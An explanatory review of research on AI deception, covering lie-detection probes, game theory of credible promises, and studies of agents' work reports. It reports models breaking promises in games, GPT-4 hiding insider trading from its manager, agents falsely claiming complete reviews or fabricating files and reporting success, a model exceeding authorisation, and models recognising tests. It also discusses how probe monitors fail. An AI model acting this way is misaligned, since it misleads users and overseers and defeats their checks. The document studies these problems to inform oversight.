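Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies told on request. The balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill's method fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on the models trained to conceal something, while its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary answers no longer separated them. The "did you lie?" probe did somewhat better, with its balanced accuracy falling from 0.81 to 0.65.

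Better training data may solve part of the problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) blames the failures on training data that are too narrow. After training on text in varied styles, probes in two of Google's Gemma 3 models scored about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. But a new style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying. When Cooney and colleagues trained Goldowsky-Dill's method on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on their wide range of prompted lies did not improve (0.81, compared with 0.84 before).

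Some of the test data are also unreliable. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, in which an answer counts as a lie if a harmful request leads the model to contradict a belief it had shown. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check this set, its answer differed from the one marked correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies. Games that record both signals and actions have an advantage here, because the record establishes the mismatch even if the intention remains uncertain.

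### Probes in games with several players

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), cited in *Lies We Can See*, used probes to detect deception in Among Us, looking at one player at a time. Rose and colleagues combined the scores of several players, since collusion takes at least two. They trained probes on committee discussions in which some members had instructions to collude, and tested them on the blackjack games. The best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models, even though the transcripts contained little evidence of collusion.

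However, no single way of combining the scores was best everywhere, so someone monitoring a new game wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The probes also transferred only partly to games in which models had started to collude without instructions. That case is more relevant to this field, where models usually break promises without being told to.

None of these tests quite matches the problem of detecting a false signal about a future action. A statement about the shape of the Earth is true or false when the model makes it, but "I will hold back" depends on a choice that the model may not have made yet. If it hasn't, there is no plan to deceive that a probe could find. Even when a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may not be using it, as Lorè and colleagues point out.

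A direct test would be to record an open model's activations as it writes its signal, train a probe on them to predict whether the action will match the signal, and try the probe on a different game. Shi and colleagues suggest adding probes to their promise experiments as a next step. For closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude, only the developers could use a probe, so it is more useful for oversight than for helping an ordinary opponent.

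### How far to trust an alarm

Even a good detector gives many false alarms if most signals are true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 signals are false, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 90 false signals and 45 true ones, so one in three of its alarms is wrong.

| Share of signals that are false | False signals caught per 1,000 signals | True signals flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
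|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

People lied in about 5% of messages in the Diplomacy games with marked lies, and at that rate more than half of the probe's alarms would be wrong. If a sender's signals were false half the time, nearly all of the alarms would be right. The sender's past record therefore helps even someone with a probe judge how seriously to take an alarm.

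Whether an alarm should change the receiver's choice also depends on the game. When 10% of signals are false, a flagged signal still has a one-third chance of being true. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, hunting stag and hunting hare are equally good at that chance, so the alarm gives the receiver no clear reason to switch to hare. In Aumann's version, the receiver should hunt stag only if the signal has more than an 87.5% chance of being true. Without a detector the chance is 90%, just enough to trust the sender. An alarm lowers it to 33% and no alarm raises it to 99%, so the receiver should hunt hare after an alarm and stag otherwise.

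False alarms also accumulate in repeated games. If the false-alarm rate is 5% a turn, a player that is honest for 20 turns has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Rose and colleagues describe a statistical method that avoids this. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each turn by how many times more likely that turn's result would be if the player sometimes lied than if it never did. If the monitor accuses the player only when the score reaches 20, an honest player has at most a 5% chance of ever being accused, however long the game lasts.

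The detector from the example raises an alarm on 13.5% of turns for a player that lies 10% of the time, and on 5% of turns for an honest player. Each alarm therefore multiplies the score by 2.7, and each quiet turn multiplies it by 0.91. Three alarms in a row bring the score to 19.7, just short of the 20 required for an accusation, so the monitor needs at least four alarms, and by then some of the false signals may already have caused harm. The guarantee also requires the detector's error rate for honest players to stay at 5% whatever happened on earlier turns. A probe that mistakes a player's assigned character for deception would repeatedly flag true signals, and the score would soon pass 20 even if the player had never lied.

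## What makes a signal credible?

A receiver that can't tell in time whether a signal is false may still have good reason to believe it if the sender would lose more than it gained by breaking its word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that promises to cooperate and then defects against a cooperating partner gains 2. The promise becomes credible if the player would lose at least 2 for breaking it, or can't break it.

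### Reputation

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and after every round there is a probability *δ* of another one. Both promise to cooperate, and if either breaks the promise, both defect from then on. A player that keeps its promise gets 3 a round. A player that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, so it gains 2 now and loses 2 in every round that follows. The expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so keeping the promise is at least as good if

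2 ≤ 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ 0.5

At 0.5, the game continues for one more round on average, which is just enough to cancel the gain. The same condition applies if the game never ends but a player values each round at *δ* times the one before, so economists also describe *δ* as patience.

If a player who breaks a promise gains *g* and then loses *L* in each later round, the patience needed to keep the promise is *g*/(*g* + *L*). The table assumes that everybody has promised to cooperate and that one broken promise ends cooperation for good.

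| Game | Gain now | Loss per later round | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and Georgalos's Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Public Goods, five players | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| Diner's Dilemma, five players | 3.8 | 1 | 0.79 |

In Shi and colleagues' ten-round games, GPT-5.2 came to keep its promises in Public Goods but broke at least 90% of its promises in every round of Diner's Dilemma. This fits the thresholds only loosely, because an agent can also become truthful by announcing that it will contribute nothing.

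The calculation also assumes that the partner always finds out. If it finds out only with probability *q*, the patience needed rises to 1/(1 + *q*), or 0.8 when *q* is a quarter. Shorter punishments also require more patience. If the partner defects for only two rounds before cooperating again, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and a single round of punishment isn't enough at any *δ* below 1. But punishing forever works badly when accidents happen. If an honest player has a 10% chance per round of appearing to break its word, cooperation has an 88% chance of ending within 20 rounds.

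Reputation can't make a promise credible in a round that both players know is the last. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, breaking a promise about round 10 has no later consequences, so both players defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can then affect round 10, so a promise about round 9 is empty too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players often don't reason that far back, but GPT-5.2's nuclear attack on the last turn of the minerals contest is an example of defection in the final round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving every round of its repeated games an 80% chance of being followed by another, so the models never know which round is the last.

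### A reputation for honesty

A player can have a reputation for a particular action, such as always cooperating, or for doing whatever it announces. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) shows why the second can be worth more. In its example, a firm sells to a new customer each period. High quality is sometimes cheap to provide and sometimes expensive, and only the firm knows which. When a customer trusts it, the firm earns 1 from high quality in a cheap period and loses 1 in an expensive one.

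Suppose high quality is cheap to provide in three periods out of four. A firm known for always providing high quality must do so even in expensive periods, so it earns an average of 0.5. A firm known for honesty can announce low quality in those periods and give up the sale, so it earns an average of 0.75. Its customers only need a record of whether its past actions matched its announcements, and don't need to know its costs.

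However, if customers believe that most firms promising high quality are dishonest, an honest firm does better to announce low quality and sell nothing, so it never gets a chance to prove them wrong. Fudenberg and co-authors show that a patient firm avoids this problem if there is a small chance each period that only one quality level is available, for instance because a contractor is ill. When only high quality is available, an honest firm must promise it, so customers can't treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. If each level is the only option 1% of the time, a patient enough firm can count on a payoff of at least 0.725.

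This guarantee also covers an opportunistic firm, which can earn the same trust by acting honestly for as long as honesty benefits it. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models receivers who are unsure of a sender's motives and can learn about its reliability only from its actions. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, but the sender sometimes does best to sacrifice it for immediate gain.

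Suppose a relationship lasts ten rounds, and the sender earns 1 point each round the receiver trusts it. A betrayal adds 2 points in an ordinary round and 8 in round 6, when the stakes are higher. After a betrayal, the receiver never trusts the sender again.

| The sender's plan | Total points |
|---|---|
| Betray in round 1 | 3 |
| Betray in round 6 | 14 |
| Betray in round 10 | 12 |
| Never betray | 10 |

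The sender does best to keep its word for five rounds and break it in the sixth, so its record until then matches an honest sender's. The receiver can protect itself by making sure that the sender never gains more from breaking its word in one round than it would from the rest of the relationship. For example, the receiver could split the decision in round 6 into several smaller ones, so that a sender who broke its word on the first would gain little and lose the benefits of the others. That may be possible in trade, but a first nuclear strike is hard to split up.

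### Costs paid now and costs paid later

A sender can also make a message believable by giving something up or risking a later loss. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders do this. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, typically because voters will punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down.

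Suppose a territory is worth 10 to a committed state and 4 to an uncommitted one. Either kind of state could win it by fighting, but fighting would reduce its payoff by 6. A rival doesn't know which kind it faces, and will give way if it expects a fight.

| Outcome | Committed state | Uncommitted state |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilises at a cost of 5, rival gives way | 5 | −1 |
| Makes a public threat, rival gives way | 10 | 4 |
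| Makes a public threat, rival resists, state fights | 4 | −2 |
| Makes a public threat, rival resists, state backs down at a cost of 3 | −3 | −3 |

Mobilising distinguishes a committed state from an uncommitted one, because an uncommitted state would lose by mobilising even if the rival gave way. A committed state loses less by making a public threat, since it loses nothing if the threat works. But once an uncommitted state has made the threat, it would rather fight and lose 2 than back down and lose 3, so if the rival resists, there will be a war that neither side wanted. The uncommitted state stays quiet only if it expects the rival to resist at least two thirds of the time.

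In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models doesn't work in every real case, which Fearon calls a puzzle.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost: instalment costs, which are spread over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later lower. In his experiments, every kind could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

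The immediate signals in Payne's crises carry neither of Fearon's costs. A model doesn't answer to voters, so a designer would have to write such costs into the rules, for instance by deducting territory from a player whose action exceeds its signal. Even then, the penalty would deter only a model that tries to keep territory.

### When lying itself is costly

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) starts from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher. Kartik adds a loss for the sender whenever they lie. The loss could come from penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying, and it grows at an increasing rate with the size of the lie.

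Senders still exaggerate. With the squared losses used earlier, let a claim of *x* when the truth is *t* cost the sender *k*(*x* − *t*)². The benefit of being believed to be slightly higher is proportional to the sender's bias *b*, and the cost of a slightly bigger lie is proportional to *k* times the lie. The two balance when the lie is about *b*/*k*. A sender with a bias of 0.1 therefore exaggerates by about 0.1 if *k* is 1, and by about 0.025 if *k* is 4. (Senders near the bottom of the range exaggerate less.)

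The receiver knows the sender exaggerates and subtracts the exaggeration. This didn't work when messages were free, because the sender could always exaggerate a little more. Rising costs limit the exaggeration, so most senders end up revealing the exact number, whereas free messages with the same bias allowed only "low" and "high". Senders with the highest numbers still all make much the same claim, because nobody can claim more than 1.

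Kartik's result implies that the receiver will underestimate an honest sender in such a population. The receiver expects exaggeration, so it will take a truthful claim of 0.6 to mean about 0.5. Senders accept the penalty for lying, even though their lies fool nobody, because telling the truth would leave them worse off.

For an announced action, a fixed cost of lying works more simply, since it is subtracted directly from the gain. In the four-player Public Goods game, breaking a promise to contribute 5 tokens gains 3.125, so a player whose cost of lying is higher than that will keep its promise. But if the cost grows with the size of the lie, the player may break its promise only in part. Suppose contributing *d* tokens fewer than promised costs 0.1*d*². Each token held back gains 0.625, so the player's best choice is to hold back 3 of the 5. A match rate would count this as a broken promise,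 just as if the player had kept all 5.

### Penalties and inspection

A promise holds if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least the gain from breaking it. With a gain of 3.125 and a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 12.5. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, the penalty must be at least 31.25.

A designer may not be able to collect a fine of 12.5 tokens, because the player that broke its promise has only 10.625 at the end of the game. If the designer can take no more than that, the probability of detection must be at least 29% for the promise to be credible. Below 29%, the designer has to improve inspection, because no fine it can collect is large enough.

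Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 5% of players that kept their promises, keeping a promise reduces the risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must rise to 15.625 to deter players from breaking promises. Honest players then pay an average of 0.78 each in fines, about a tenth of what they earn, and a larger fine would increase that amount.

Penalties have one big advantage over reputation in that they don't depend on future interactions. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if the fine and the risk of closure for poor quality are large enough, an inspected firm will choose high quality however impatient it is. A fine collected after the last round would likewise deter a player with no rounds left.

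Players can also put up the penalty in advance. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of social tasks for language models, includes one in which each side posts a deposit of 2 before cooperating and loses it if it breaches the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a deposit of 2 would exactly cancel the gain from defecting against a cooperator. With a larger deposit, cooperating would be better whatever the other player did. With a deposit, nobody has to collect the fine afterwards, but somebody still has to hold the money and decide what counts as a breach.

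Leaving punishment to the players themselves is riskier. In public-goods experiments with people, contributions rise when players can pay to punish one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested this with language models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, in one case by 53% of what the players started with. In the median case, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

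This correlation doesn't show that punishment caused the fall, since agents may also punish more because others contribute less. Punishment was also less needed than in human groups, where contributions usually decline over time, because seven of eleven models ended the game contributing more than at the start. Still, a penalty deters only if players expect to avoid it by contributing, and these results give reason not to assume that models will penalize mainly low contributors.

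### Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other

Before the game begins, a commitment device changes what a player can do or what it will receive. A *contract* makes payments between the players depend on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could agree that one who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 2 instead of 5, so each player would do better to cooperate if the other does.

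A *mediator* is a third party that can move on a player's behalf. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. Two players who delegate get 3 each. If one of them plays for itself instead, it faces a defector and gets at most 1. Delegating is also safe, because a player whose partner doesn't delegate gets what it would have got by defecting. The players don't have to trust each other as long as they both trust the mediator.

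Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, does without the third party. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it picks a move. Both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both do so, the texts match and both players get 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a game played once. Tennenholtz proves that the same method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to hurt it.

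The program amounts to a promise, "I will cooperate if you will", that the other side can check. But it compares text exactly, so a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space would count as different, and both players would defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text, so two programs that behave the same way are treated the same way.

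Although language models are software, nobody can read a model's weights and see what it will do, and two copies of one model can behave differently if their prompts differ. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a player may modify its code after the other side has inspected it. It also points out that contracts leave cases uncovered and are costly to enforce, and that mediators can have interests of their own. With each device, the receiver must decide whether to trust something else instead of the sender, which helps only if that decision is easier.

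### What happened when models got these devices

Tewolde and colleagues compared most of these devices in the same games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players have an incentive to undercut each other's price. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% is what the models would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

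| Device | Average earnings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partner each round, visible record going back to partners' partners | 23% | – |
| New partner each round, visible record of that partner only | 32% | – |
| Same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps. When there is no device, this process drives out the few models that still cooperate, and when there is one, it drives out the models that use it badly.

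Selfish players could in theory sustain full cooperation with almost any of these devices, so the differences come from how the models used them. The visible records did worst. Models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as the theory of reputation requires. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. A good record is worth little if it earns less trust than none at all. (Partners without a record appear only at the start, so this may partly reflect cooperation declining over time.)

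With a fixed partner, it made little difference whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90%. This is consistent with the patience condition, because all three values are above the 50% threshold for this Prisoner's Dilemma. A test at 30% would better show whether models respond to the expected length of the game.

The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed one, they all voted, and the winning proposal took effect. Most proposals were sound. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other agents did, and 81% did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One good proposal was often enough, since the other agents usually recognised and accepted it.

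Contracts were less effective at sharing the gains fairly. Gemini, answering without reasoning, earned 114% of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The software enforced every contract and ran every mediator exactly as announced, which *Conditional Recall* expects to go wrong elsewhere.

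These games also measure cooperation rather than honesty, as Shi and colleagues note about the benchmark. The agents did not announce their moves, so they had no promises to break. If a contract makes cooperation the best choice, an agent's announcement that it will cooperate should be believable, but that is an inference from the payoffs.

### Can training make a model keep its word?

Training a model to be honest might work like a dislike of lying, the third deterrent in Kartik's model. It would not need an inspector, as a fine does, and it would still apply in the last round, when reputation no longer matters. If the dislike had a fixed strength, the model would keep its promises when it had little to gain by breaking them and break them when it had a lot to gain.

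In the one-shot games of Shi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini broke promises to contribute as little as a single token in Public Goods, for a gain of between 0.5 and 0.7. Any aversion it had to lying must have been too weak to outweigh that gain. Qwen3 30B kept promises when breaking them would have gained it 3.5, but it broke promises in other games, so no single level of aversion describes its behavior.

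An aversion to lying fits the Llama agents even less well. They announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and gave up money by doing so. An aversion to lying can stop a model from telling profitable lies, but it can't explain unprofitable ones, which an aversion strong enough to affect behavior should have eliminated first.

Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in Weakest Link, but when all players in that game announce the same effort, none can gain by deviating from it. In Volunteer's Dilemma, where a player can gain by leaving the job to somebody else, it broke most of its promises. So even if a model keeps every promise in one game, that gives little assurance that it will be honest in another where it can gain by lying.

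These experiments don't measure what honesty training achieves, because neither set compared a model before and after such training. Training against making false statements may also not have applied in the one-shot games, where the models were assigned their announcements. But in the ten-round games, agents often planned to break announcements they had written themselves. Shi and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. Whatever honesty training these models had doesn't seem to have reliably outweighed the payoffs, though this doesn't show that such training can't do so.

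Even if training works, the receiver has to know about it, and a model trained to be honest sends the same words as one that wasn't. An honest model could also mislead a receiver by staying silent. Kartik extends his analysis to senders who may say nothing or speak vaguely without penalty. If the penalty for lying is large enough, the receiver will suspect that a silent sender has bad news, because one with good news would have shared it. But a language model's receiver might not draw that conclusion.

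### When it is better not to be believed

Credibility can also hurt a sender, because a credible announcement of restraint may invite an attack. Suppose a rival would gain 10 from attacking if the sender doesn't retaliate and lose 20 if it does. Attacking has a positive expected value only if the chance of retaliation is below one third. If the rival initially puts that chance at 40%, it holds back. If the sender then honestly announces that it won't retaliate, and the rival believes it, the rival attacks and the sender is worse off.

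In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the announcement isn't self-signalling, because a sender that plans restraint doesn't want the rival to believe it. The sender would do better to say nothing, but Payne's design doesn't allow that. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint invited attacks in the open-ended games, though the evidence for this is weak. He also cites an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative in that tournament and did catastrophically in hostile surroundings.

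The objection applies to unconditional promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that credibly promises to cooperate whatever happens gets 0 against a selfish partner, who defects and gets 5. If the player instead credibly promises to cooperate only as long as its partner does, it gets 3, provided the partner is patient enough. Mediators and programs that read each other's code work because they make this conditional promise believable, including the threat to defect if the partner does.

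In a crisis, the conditional promise includes a threat, which may be harder to believe than the rest of the promise because a leader might not want to retaliate once the damage is done. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. But nobody can reconsider an automatic response, so one triggered by nuclear moves would have answered each of the 46 accidents in his games as if it were a deliberate attack.

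## Does the same problem arise when agents report on their own work?

In the games, the player reading a message is often a rival. Outside the games, people mostly rely on what a model reports because they have given it work to do. An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by editing files, running commands or sending emails. It reports what it plans to do or what it has done, and the user sees few of the steps in between. The report is a signal and the steps are hidden actions, so the two can differ, as they can in the games.

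The comparison isn't exact, because an agent usually reports after it has acted, as in Taylor and Bergen's experiments, so a change of plan can't explain a false report. The agent and the user are also both supposed to want the work done, and by Farrell and Rabin's reasoning a shared aim makes a message believable even when there is no penalty for lying. But if training has rewarded the agent for seeming to succeed, it gains when the user believes "done", whether or not the work is finished, and the message is no longer self-signalling. Finally, the agent's tool calls are often logged, so someone willing to make the effort can check the report against the log.

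### Paying for work that nobody can watch

Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries. The result depends on effort and luck, and the worker dislikes effort and risk. Pay that depends on the result gives the worker a reason to try, which a fixed wage doesn't, but it also punishes the worker for bad luck.

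In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a fixed 0.25 for an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time *x*, the best contract pays

(*x* + 0.5)² / 4

The repairman then gets 0.06 if the machine fails at once and 1 if it runs for 1.5 units of time. Even so, he makes only half the effort, and the machine runs half as long on average. (The exact numbers depend on how much weight the contract gives to each side's interests.)

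Pay rises with *x* because a long running time is evidence of effort. Holmstrom proves that any further information about the action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off, unless it adds nothing to what the result already reveals. A patchy record of the repairman's visits would help the owner tell laziness from bad luck, so the repairman would carry less risk. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* calls this the result economists believe to be the most robust in the study of moral hazard. Dye and Sridharan (2005) show a limit to it in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*. When an agent must both produce a project and announce honestly when it is finished, whether a piece of information belongs in the contract also depends on how severe the conflict between the two sides is.

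The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models. A model earns no wage, and the nearest equivalent is the reward it gets in training. There is also no obvious reason to think a model is risk-averse, and Holmstrom notes that the problem can be avoided when the worker is indifferent to risk. But the employer in Holmstrom's proof sees the true result, while a user who accepts a false "done" does not. A training process that scores the report doesn't measure the result either. Logs can therefore help in a simpler way, by showing whether the result exists.

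### A trader that hid its reasons

In an early experiment by Scheurer and co-authors (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio for a simulated company. It received an insider tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to deceive.

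The model reported the trade but concealed what it had known when it traded, so this is closer to hidden information than to hidden action. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that studies of this type give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. The experiment showed that a model could deceive the people it worked for, but it did not measure how often agents do so in ordinary work.

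### Reviews that nobody finished

Smyth and colleagues gave agents ordinary work, with no pressure or reason to lie. Twelve models reviewed collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and reported how they had done it. The researchers then checked the log, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The table shows six of the models. Its last column shows how often the claim "I reviewed everything" was true, treating it like an announcement in the Stag Hunt. The calculation counts every complete review as having come with such a claim, so the real figures may be lower.

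| Model | Saw every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Claims of a full review that were true, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 0% | 25% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 48% | 14% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 34% | 22% | 3% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 44% | 31% | 3% | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 8% | 54% | 20% | 69% |
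| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 36% | 19% | 13% | 47% |

Across all the models, when an agent claimed a full review, the chance that it had seen every file rose from 32% to at most 47%. Grok's claims were the most credible, but only because it usually said nothing about the files it had skipped.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (77%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

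These rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and made them demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Gemini refused three of the tasks, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.

### Reports under pressure

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) added pressure to everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. An agent might receive a notice from someone in authority, find a corrupted file or reach a search limit. It could still report honestly in each of the 477 versions. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the report with what the agent had already seen and did not count an honestly reported failure as deception.

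In one task, agents had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got a higher score for task completion, so training on this score would have rewarded the fabrication.

Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports in the 472 runs that the judge could decide. The rate of deceptive reports was 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge reached no verdict on 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, and if all of those had been deceptive, the model's rate would have been about 17%. These figures are for the pressured versions, so on their own they don't show how much the pressure contributed.

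*DecepEval* (2026) compared agents with and without such incentives and found more deception with them in all three of its tasks. But in one case the instruction urged the agent to report success on a security procedure that it hadn't been able to verify. An agent that did so was partly following orders, the same difficulty as with Payne's character briefs. An earlier study, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), obstructed the work instead. When a download failed, for example, some agents made up the file's contents, saved them and reported success. All 11 agents tested showed behaviour of this kind.

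### What happens in real use

Developers' conversations with coding agents are better evidence of how common the problem is. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 real reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The paper also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, and in only 4% had it misdescribed its actions, for example by listing an edit it had never made.

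In most of these false reports, the agent did roughly what it said, but the work didn't have the effect it claimed. In one case, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Such reports don't involve a gap between signal and action in the narrow sense.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of objections fell. The growth may partly reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which had more such episodes, since the growth was not statistically significant within either type of agent alone. The study also can't count false reports that nobody noticed.

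According to AI News, OpenAI's monitoring system found deception and concealed uncertainty each in less than 1% of the traffic from its own staff's coding agents. These figures are far lower than the 37% but don't contradict it, because Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, including honest errors, and calculated their percentage from reports instead of all traffic.

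### What developers have said about their models

Developers have started to publish tests of this behaviour. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so this training did not solve the problem for long, feasible tasks.

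*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims about the model's own actions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Anthropic found the model more honest in agent tasks than the previous Opus model. Such comparisons can show progress, but they don't show that misleading claims are now rare.

The most consequential case so far is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the model's release, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives two reasons, citing The Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,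 said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authorisation or reporting its work to users.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Persistence can conflict with staying within limits, and Jain said the balance is difficult to find. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the original report didn't name the evaluations.

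Without published rates, "more deceptive" is hard to interpret, because a model could be more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and still deceive rarely. GPT-6 Astra had a low rate of deception in AgentDecept, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* says that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra often recognised when it was being tested, and that Apollo thought this greatly reduced the value of its tests.

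### False reports and honest mistakes

A log can show that a report is false, but not always that the agent had reason to know.

| Case | What the record shows | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Homemade label sent as the original (Zhang and colleagues) | The agent saw the failure, replaced the file and hid the replacement | False report |
| Inbox "cleaned up" with no emails deleted (Zhang and colleagues) | The agent ran out of searches, deleted nothing and reported success | False report |
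| Four files added to a list of six, total given as 14 (Yang and colleagues) | The work was real, and the agent corrected the total when asked | Probably an honest mistake |
| Database repair that didn't work (Yang and colleagues) | The agent added real code but found the flaw only after a complaint | Probably an honest mistake |
| Full review claimed with files unread (Smyth and colleagues) | The claim contradicts the agent's own log | False report, but the agent may have lost track |
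| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI described the behaviour only in general terms | Can't be classified |

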